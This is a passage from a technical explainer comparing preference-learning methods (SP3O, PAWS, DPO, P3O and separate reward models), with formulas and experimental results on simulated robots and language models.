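Both 2023 methods learn from recorded behaviour. Other methods let the agent act, then collect comparisons of what it just did and update the policy. One of these is P3O, which *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) introduced for language models. P3O bases its updates on the difference in reward between two answers, so any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt cancels. Like DPO, it compares only answers to the same prompt.

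ZPG, the zeroth-order method from 2024, avoids these restrictions by comparing policies. It nudges all the policy's weights in a random direction, runs the old and new versions, and moves towards whichever produces the preferred behaviour. This works even when transitions are random, but one comparison gives little information about how to change each of thousands of weights. Methods that calculate a gradient usually learn faster, especially with large networks.

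SP3O, the 2026 method that Assmus and colleagues developed, extends P3O to clips with different starting states. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The current policy runs for several episodes, and the program cuts the trajectories into clips and pairs them at random.
2. Several judges compare each pair, and the program estimates from their answers how much better one clip is than the other.
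3. The program updates the policy several times using these estimates, then starts again with new behaviour.

The second stage runs the Bradley-Terry model backwards. If a share $\hat p$ of the judges prefers the first clip, the estimated difference in return is

$$D = \log\frac{\hat p}{1 - \hat p}.$$

If 40 out of 50 judges prefer the first clip, $D$ is log 4, or 1.39, with a standard error of about 0.35. If all 50 agree, $D$ is infinite, so the calculation depends on judges disagreeing at the rate the logistic function predicts. Knox and colleagues objected to relying on noise in this way when learning a reward. The judges might also disagree because they want different things, in which case $D$ would measure how popular the first clip is.

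The estimates describe clips from the policy at the start of the round, but the policy changes with every update. SP3O corrects for this with importance weights. If the new policy makes every action in a 5-step clip 1.1 times as likely, the clip's weight is $1.1^5$, or 1.61. The loss for one pair is

$$-\min\left(D\prod_k u_k v_k,\;\; D\prod_k \bar u_k \bar v_k\right).$$

Here $u_k$ is the ratio of new to old probability for step $k$ of the first clip, and $v_k$ is the corresponding ratio for the second clip, but it uses the policy from the previous update. The bars mark ratios limited to between 0.8 and 1.2. This is called clipping, which is unrelated to video clips. If the first clip is better and the policy has already made each action in it more than 1.2 times as likely, the second product is smaller and no longer changes, so this comparison stops raising the probabilities of those actions.

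Only the first clip's ratios change during an update, so the program uses each pair twice, which requires no extra labels. The second time, it swaps the clips and reverses the sign of $D$.

A clip that starts in a good position tends to win, whatever its actions. This makes the updates noisier but doesn't bias them, because the better starting position helps good and bad actions taken from it equally. Assmus and colleagues prove that, while the policy is still close to the one that produced the clips, the expected update points in the same direction as it would for the full task. The proof assumes that judges take into account what the policy will probably do after the clip ends.

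### How SP3O compared

Assmus and colleagues tested SP3O on three simulated robots against P3O, ZPG and online DPO, a version of DPO that collects new pairs from the current policy at every update. The other methods compared whole trajectories, while SP3O compared clips of 5, 20 or 50 steps. All the policies started from random weights and trained for 100 updates, and the results averaged 100 runs. This is how the average reward per step changed as the episodes got longer:

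| Robot | SP3O | Online DPO | P3O | ZPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | rose | rose | flat | fell |
| Cheetah | flat | fell | flat | fell |
| Swimmer | rose | fell | fell | fell |

With the longest episodes, SP3O did best on all three robots with at least one of its three clip lengths. Trying three lengths gave it more chances to do best, though, and the researchers left out robots whose episodes often end early, which probably excludes the standard Hopper. The simulators' physics is also deterministic, so the tests support using short clips but provide little evidence about random transitions.

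They also trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, to write less toxic text. A program scored the toxicity. SP3O split each continuation into sentences and compared those, while P3O and online DPO compared whole continuations. At the same distance from the original model, SP3O was less toxic than online DPO and about equal to P3O. When the continuations grew from 64 to 256 tokens, SP3O learned faster and the other two learned more slowly, probably because longer texts gave SP3O more pairs to compare.

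In this test, the program gave each pair one preference label, and SP3O replaced $D$ with +1 or −1. The method can therefore work without a panel of judges, at least when the labels are consistent, but it then does not account for how much better one sentence is than another.

### The cost of a panel

In the robot tests, each estimate used 50 simulated answers. The other methods that train on trajectory pairs compared 45 pairs per update, which is 90,000 steps when episodes last 1,000 steps. Cutting the same amount of behaviour into 50-step clips gives 900 pairs. With 50 answers per pair, 100 updates would require 4.5 million answers. People would need about 6,000 hours to give them at the 750 labels an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assumed. By comparison, the 2017 robots learned from 700 human labels each.

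SP3O has no reward model to apply old answers to new behaviour, so it needs new answers in every round. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge this and limit the method to settings where feedback is easy to get. They suggest using rules or an AI system as the judge, or training a model to predict people's preferences. Training such a model would bring back much of the reward modelling that SP3O was meant to avoid.

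### Keeping the advantages but updating on whole clips

Taranovic and colleagues take a middle course with PAWS. They still learn a number for every step from comparisons, but interpret it as an advantage and use only the total for each clip. The policy imitates the recorded clips, giving clip $\tau$ a weight of

$$w(\tau) = e^{A(\tau)/\lambda},$$

where $A(\tau)$ is the sum of the advantages in the clip. This comes from the same kind of formula as DPO, with clips in place of answers and the recorded data in place of the original model. Adding a constant to every advantage multiplies all the weights by the same factor, so it changes nothing as long as the clips are equally long.

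The number $\lambda$ sets how selective the imitation is. Suppose three clips have totals of 2, 1 and 0. With $\lambda = 1$, they get 67%, 24% and 9% of the weight. With $\lambda = 0.5$, they get 87%, 12% and 2%, and the policy learns almost entirely from the best one. Taranovic and colleagues set $\lambda$ through the effective number of clips,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2},$$

where $p_i$ is clip $i$'s share of the total weight. This number is 2.0 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. For the robot arms, they chose $\lambda$ so that $n_{\text{eff}}$ was 10% of the clips. This worked well with 500 labels, but with only 50 a larger share was better, because a few clips are not enough to learn from.

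These are the average success rates on ten Meta-World tasks, over ten runs each:

| Method | 50 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating all clips equally | 46.2% | 57.3% |
| Inverse preference learning | 45.7% | 59.8% |
| Contrastive preference learning | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| PAWS, simple network | 50.8% | 78.3% |
| PAWS, transformer | 51.6% | 78.2% |

With 50 labels, inverse and contrastive preference learning did no better than imitation that ignored the labels. PAWS did slightly better, but the margin was small compared with the variation between runs. With 500 labels, its lead was much clearer, and it also beat Preference Transformer, which had the best result among the methods with a learned reward, at 73.5%.

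Taranovic and colleagues tested two versions of PAWS on four walking and running robots, with two label budgets. At least one version beat every other method in all eight comparisons, but both versions did so in only five, not in all eight as the paper claims. On the cheetah with 50 labels, for example, the version with the simple network scored 810, well below plain imitation at 1,019.

The best evidence for updating on whole clips comes from a test that changed only whether the policy trained on whole clips or on the advantages of single steps. With single steps, success with 500 labels fell from 78% to 67% with the simple network and to 63% with the transformer. In another test, the advantage function learned from 64-step clips, but the policy trained on shorter pieces of them. Success fell steadily as the pieces got shorter, from 78.2% with the full clips to 64.3% with 8-step pieces.

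The recorded behaviour suited this approach because it came from four policies, ranging from poor to good, so most clips were good or bad throughout. But if Hopper takes off perfectly and then lands on its head, PAWS gives both movements the same weight. Taranovic and colleagues accept that weighting single steps would probably work better for such mixed clips.

A program produced the labels in these tests from an expert policy's log-probabilities, which match the assumption that people judge by advantages. The researchers also had ten people who were not authors compare 50 pairs for each of two tasks. With these human labels, the simple-network version of PAWS pressed a button in 56% of attempts and opened a door in 86%, against 45% and 74% for plain imitation, which ignores the labels. Contrastive preference learning succeeded in 48% and 56%, so it did worse than plain imitation on the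 door.

The methods differ in what they learn and in where they can be used:

| Method | What it learns | Starting states in a pair | Transitions | New experience during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Policy | Must be the same | Must be deterministic | No, except in online DPO |
| P3O | Policy | Must be the same | Must be deterministic | Yes |
| Inverse preference learning | $Q$-function, usually with a separate policy | Can differ | Can be random | No |
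| Contrastive preference learning | Policy | Can differ | Can be random | No |
| SP3O | Policy | Can differ | Can be random | Yes, with new labels each round |
| PAWS | Advantage function, then policy | Can differ | Can be random | No |

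## When does a separate reward model do better than direct preference learning?

A developer with a set of labelled answer pairs can train a language model on them directly with DPO, or can first fit a reward model to the labels and then use reinforcement learning. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that both methods lead to the same policy if training finds the exact optimum and the policy and reward networks can express the same rewards. If training also penalizes moving away from an original model, the policy network must be able to represent the best policy. A reward model learns about people's preferences only from their labels, so its scores for new answers add no information about those preferences.

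For language models, training a separate reward model still usually gives better results than direct preference learning. Swamy and colleagues cite comparisons by universities, companies and open-source developers in which it beat DPO on fixed data, so at least one of the proof's assumptions must fail in practice.

### A simple reward can need a complicated policy

In a maze with 400 cells, the reward is easy to describe as a bonus for reaching the exit and a small penalty for each step, but a policy needs the right direction for every cell. A network can learn the reward from comparisons showing that people prefer routes that reach the exit. Learning the policy directly requires labels that show the best direction in each of the 400 cells, including those that few routes visit. Once the reward is known, reinforcement learning can work out the directions using computation instead of labels.

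Swamy and colleagues use a maze example like this one and think the same thing happens with language models, because judging an answer is often easier than writing one. This can happen even though their proof seems to rule it out, since the proof covers networks that can express exactly the same rewards. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they can represent complicated ones. The reward model can therefore learn a simple reward, and reinforcement learning then only needs to search policies that are optimal for simple rewards.

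DPO has no such shortcut, because what it learns for each token is closer to a $Q$-function than to a reward. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the value of adding token $a$ to text $s$ is

$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{\text{endings}} e^{r(\text{whole answer})}.$$

If a first word allows two endings, with rewards of 2 and 0, the word's value is $\log(e^2 + e^0) = 2.13$. The policy has to account for both endings to give the first word the right probability, but a reward model only has to score each finished answer.

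To test their explanation, they trained open language models from the Pythia family to summarise Reddit posts. In one version, DPO used the pairs people had labelled. In the other, a reward model fitted to the same labels ranked 25 new summaries of each post, and DPO trained on the best and worst. Both versions used the same starting model, training algorithm and settings. With GPT-4o as the judge, the version with a reward model won 10 to 12 percentage points more often.

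If the explanation is right, the gap should disappear when the reward is as complicated as the policy. Two tasks tested this. In the first, the summaries were only two words long, so writing them required hardly any planning, and the reward model raised the win rate by at most about 1 point. The second used ROUGE-L as the reward, which measures how many words of a reference summary appear in the same order in the new one. A network that stores the reference well enough to compute this score could also output the reference. The reward model brought no improvement on this task, but this result is less convincing. A reward model without access to the reference will probably rank new summaries badly, so any explanation that relies on an accurate reward model would predict the same failure.

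They also found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked good summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which fits the idea that the reward is simple. However, the gap should eventually close as labels are added, and it stayed roughly constant over the range they tried. They think closing it would take far more labels than the dataset contains, which may be true, but this prediction remains untested.

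### When one network is too limited

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, ask what happens if a network can't represent what it is supposed to learn. They first assume unlimited labels and perfect training:

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy network represent the best policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both approaches find the best policy |
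| Yes | No | The reward model does at least as well as DPO |
| No | Yes | DPO does at least as well as the reward model |
| No | No | Either can win, but they tie if both networks can express the same rewards |

When the policy model is too limited to represent the best policy, reinforcement learning aims for the available policy with the highest reward after subtracting the KL penalty, while DPO aims for the one that best predicts people's choices. Many of those choices may be between two poor answers. If only the reward model is limited, reinforcement learning optimises the wrong reward, a problem DPO avoids because it doesn't use a separate reward model.

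Shi and colleagues give an example in which online DPO does no better than ordinary DPO for a limited policy, even though the policy's new answers get true preference labels. But if the policy and the reward model are limited in the same way, online DPO can beat both ordinary DPO and training with a reward model, because the labels concentrate on answers the policy is likely to give.

Shi and colleagues checked these predictions with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, averaging over three runs. When they froze half of the policy's layers and supplied a perfect reward model, reinforcement learning beat online DPO. When they trained only the last part of the reward model, online DPO did better. These experiments support the theory, but they don't show which weakness is more common, because the researchers created both on purpose. Shi and colleagues expect the policy to be the weaker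 model more often, because it has a harder function to learn than a reward model of the same size.

Their argument about limited data also depends on the reward being simple. They consider answers of two tokens, where the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of its $d$ features. The policy must also take into account what could follow the first token, and this can involve all $d$ features. With $n$ labels, the squared error in the predicted reward differences then grows roughly as

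$$\frac{k\log d}{n}\ \text{for a reward model,} \qquad \frac{d}{n}\ \text{for DPO.}$$

With 1,000 features, 50 of which matter, the numerators are 345 for the reward model and 1,000 for direct preference learning. The reward model would therefore need about a third as many labels, ignoring constants the formulas omit. Earlier work cited in the paper found that between 4.2% and 7.5% of features matter, which suggests that 5% is realistic.

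The proof has limited relevance to ordinary training, because the reward model achieves the lower error only with a method that explicitly limits how many features it uses, which standard reward models don't do. The proof that DPO cannot do better also applies only from roughly $d^2$ labels, or a million in this example. The experiments are more relevant to small datasets. Shi and colleagues trained ordinary reward models on 1,000 to 9,000 labels and found that their advantage over the rewards implied by DPO appeared as the number of labels fell.

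### Is it the reward model or the fresh answers?

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), by Xu and colleagues, compared DPO with PPO, which trains on new answers throughout. According to Shi and colleagues, PPO did better in that paper's safety and programming tests when the reward signal was perfect. They also note that DPO beat PPO in one of Rafailov and colleagues' 2023 tests, where the reward model was fairly weak. These early results are consistent with the theory, but they can't separate the effect of the reward model from the effect of training on new answers, because the comparisons changed several things at once.

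*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* used the same training algorithm in both versions, but the version with a reward model was also the one with new answers. One of its side experiments comes closer to separating the two effects. GPT-4o labelled a new dataset of the starting model's own summaries. On this dataset, plain DPO did about as well as DPO with a reward model that relabelled summaries from the same starting model. So the reward model gave no clear advantage when the answers already came from the model being trained. But after DPO had changed the policy, the reward model could rank the new policy's summaries, and training on those rankings improved the policy again without any new labels from GPT-4o.

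Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, instead kept the source of the labels the same and changed how often the policy supplied new answers. They trained a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. A program checked its answers to maths problems, and an existing reward model scored its answers to ordinary requests. They also tested GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that writes a group of answers to each prompt and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval, is a set of requests on which a language model judges the answers:

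| Training | Maths problems solved (Math500) | AlpacaEval win rate, GPT-4 as judge | Arena-Hard score, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| DPO, answers written beforehand | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| DPO, policy refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| DPO, policy refreshed every update | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

Generating fresh answers during training made a large difference, especially on ordinary requests. The choice between DPO and GRPO mattered less, and neither was consistently better. Even the DPO run with answers written beforehand got its labels from the program or the reward model, so the study didn't test training without a separate judge. In studies like this one, "online DPO" updates the policy directly but still relies on a separate judge for its labels.

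The effect of the reward model alone is clearer in Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They fitted a separate preference model to the labels and used its predictions to soften the labels on the same old answers. If a person chose the first answer and the preference model gives that choice a probability of 70%, the new label might be 85% instead of 100%. The policy then trains with the DPO loss on these softer labels, a method they call DP3O. They compared it with ordinary DPO and with iterative DPO, in which the preference model labels three rounds of new answers. The policy was a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, and a larger model supplied the original labels and judged the results:

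| Method | Separate preference model | New answers | Average win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | No | 63.3% | 0.9 hours |
| DP3O | Yes | No | 68.0% | 1.6 hours |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | Yes | 72.7% | 2.7 hours |

Adding the preference model raised the win rate by 4.7 points, and adding new answers raised it by another 4.7. Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO, which understates the second gain. Softening the labels with a DPO policy's implied preferences worked less well, so the benefit doesn't come from softer labels alone. On two larger models, DP3O's advantage over DPO was smaller, with length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates of 17.6% against 15.1% and 19.3% against 18.2%.

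These experiments suggest that a reward model helps in two ways. It predicts preferences somewhat better than DPO does, and it can label the policy's new answers without anyone having to read them. If people labelled those answers instead, the policy might do just as well without a reward model, but they would have to keep labelling throughout training.

### Answers outside the labelled data

Swamy and colleagues compared the scores of ordinary reward models with those implied by DPO and a version of DPO that leaves out the original model. Ordinary reward models were the most accurate on new pairs of the same kind as the training data, and standard DPO was the least accurate. The order was the same when they used the scores to pick the best of many new summaries. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that their separate preference model was better at picking the best and worst of up to 16 new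 answers.

One possible reason is that DPO memorises training labels more easily. When Zhang and colleagues flipped the labels at random, DPO could still learn to reproduce all of them, while the separate preference model stayed at chance. They suggest that the difference comes from the last layer of each network. The preference model's last layer produces a single number, but the policy's produces a score for every token in the vocabulary and so has far more adjustable weights.

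DPO can also raise the probability of answers that nobody has judged. In an example from *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, a model has three possible answers. People prefer the first to the second, and the original model never gives the third. A policy that gives them with probabilities of 10%, 0% and 90% minimises the DPO loss, because the second answer's probability is zero and the third doesn't appear in the loss. PPO wouldn't learn this policy, because giving the third answer would make the KL penalty infinite. A real language model gives every answer some probability, but the problem remains for answers that are very unlikely under the original model.

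Reinforcement learning measures the KL penalty on answers the policy currently generates, whereas DPO compares the policy with the original model only on the answers in its dataset. If each pair has one label, DPO's loss also keeps falling as the preferred answer's lead over the other grows, so no finite lead minimises it. Removing the reward model therefore doesn't prevent overoptimisation, as the 2024 work on scaling laws for direct methods also showed.

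Adding a KL penalty measured on new answers reduces DPO's disadvantage but doesn't eliminate it, according to studies that Swamy and colleagues cite. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) instead changes the DPO loss to correct for bad labels, overoptimisation and long-winded answers. In its online experiment, the version with all three corrections had the highest length-controlled win rate.

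Neither approach is safe from bad labels. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which DPO was more sensitive than PPO to the quality of its data. But a reward model can also spread its mistakes to new answers, as Zhang and colleagues found when they reversed some of the labels:

| Share of labels reversed | DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO |
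|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 11.3% |

With 45% of the labels reversed, iterative DPO made the policy much worse than the starting model, and the policy got worse with each round. The preference model was barely better than guessing, but it still labelled one new answer as the winner and another as the loser. Ordinary DPO used only the original pairs, so it didn't train on these unreliable new labels. This is an extreme case, with far more errors than the Atari annotators made. At the 30% error rate, the preference model still helped.

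### Simulated robots

For control tasks, the most useful comparison comes from baselines that Taranovic and colleagues ran alongside PAWS. One was contrastive preference learning. Another was P-IQL, which first learns a number for each step from the preferences and then trains the policy on recorded behaviour with implicit Q-learning, an offline reinforcement learning algorithm. The results are averages over ten runs, as success rates for the robot arms and returns for the other robots:

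| Tasks | Labels | Imitation, ignoring labels | Contrastive preference learning | P-IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten robot-arm tasks | 50 | 46.2% | 42.9% | 48.9% |
| Ten robot-arm tasks | 500 | 57.3% | 67.6% | 70.7% |
| Ant | 500 | 593 | 563 | 847 |
| Cheetah | 500 | 1,085 | 950 | 1,031 |
| Hopper | 500 | 401 | 398 | 571 |
| Walker | 500 | 266 | 446 | 947 |

On the robot arms, learning in two stages had a small advantage. With 500 labels, contrastive preference learning did better than P-IQL, the two-stage method, on four of the ten tasks, including pressing a button and opening a drawer, and tied on one. P-IQL was far ahead on the ant and the walker. With 50 labels, the two methods were much closer on all four walking and running robots, and neither clearly beat imitation.

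The labels don't explain why contrastive preference learning did worse, because they suited its assumptions. The maze argument doesn't fit well either, because the number that P-IQL learns for each step is an advantage, not a reward, and so should be about as hard to learn as the policy. The second stage may have helped, for example because implicit Q-learning avoids relying on actions that don't appear in the recordings.

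Using the human labels for two of the robot-arm tasks, P-IQL pressed the button in 53% of attempts and opened the door in 64%, ahead of contrastive preference learning on both. On the door task, P-IQL still did worse than imitation, but Preference Transformer, which also learns a reward first, did slightly better than imitation, at 77%.

Assmus and colleagues argue for removing the reward model in control tasks because it takes extra memory, complicates the system and may be wrong about behaviour unlike its training data. But they compared SP3O only with other direct methods, so their experiments don't show whether it would beat a method that uses a good reward model.

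### Cost, stability and reuse

DPO needs the least computation when the pairs already exist. It needs the policy and a copy of the original model, while PPO usually also needs a reward model and a network that estimates values. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, iterative DPO took almost three times as long as ordinary DPO, mainly because the policy had to generate new answers and the preference model had to label them. Refreshing the policy less often can save some of this time. In the Llama experiments, many answers could be generated in parallel between refreshes, with little or no loss in quality if the refreshes were frequent enough.

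Direct training is also supposed to be more stable than reinforcement learning, but Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO training suddenly diverge. This happened less often when they changed a setting of the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights. On maths problems, answers could become very short and less accurate if the reference model in the DPO loss stayed fixed while the policy changed. On ordinary requests, answers grew longer because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores. Training with DPO therefore doesn't protect a policy from flaws in the reward model that supplies the labels.

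Developers can use both offline and online data. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a recent family of open models, reports tests of several ways to combine offline and online DPO. Offline training can use existing labels cheaply, and online training can then correct the answers the policy gives after it has changed.

A separate reward model is also easier to check before any policy trains on it. A developer can give it an answer that recommends landing a backflip with straight knees and see whether the score is low, although the score won't include a reason. The same reward model can filter the answers of several language models. DPO's implied reward can also filter answers. Swamy and colleagues found that using it to filter a DPO policy's own summaries improved them, but an ordinary reward model improved them significantly more.

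Reuse could matter even more for a robot. If Hopper got a heavier leg, its old policy would probably send the wrong motor commands, but a good backflip would still look much the same. A reward model that scores rotation and landing could train a new policy, while a directly trained policy contains no separate description of the goal. Someone would still have to compare some of the new flips, because the heavier robot would move in ways that nobody had judged. Ibarz and colleagues' frozen reward models failed badly on some games even when the game stayed the same.
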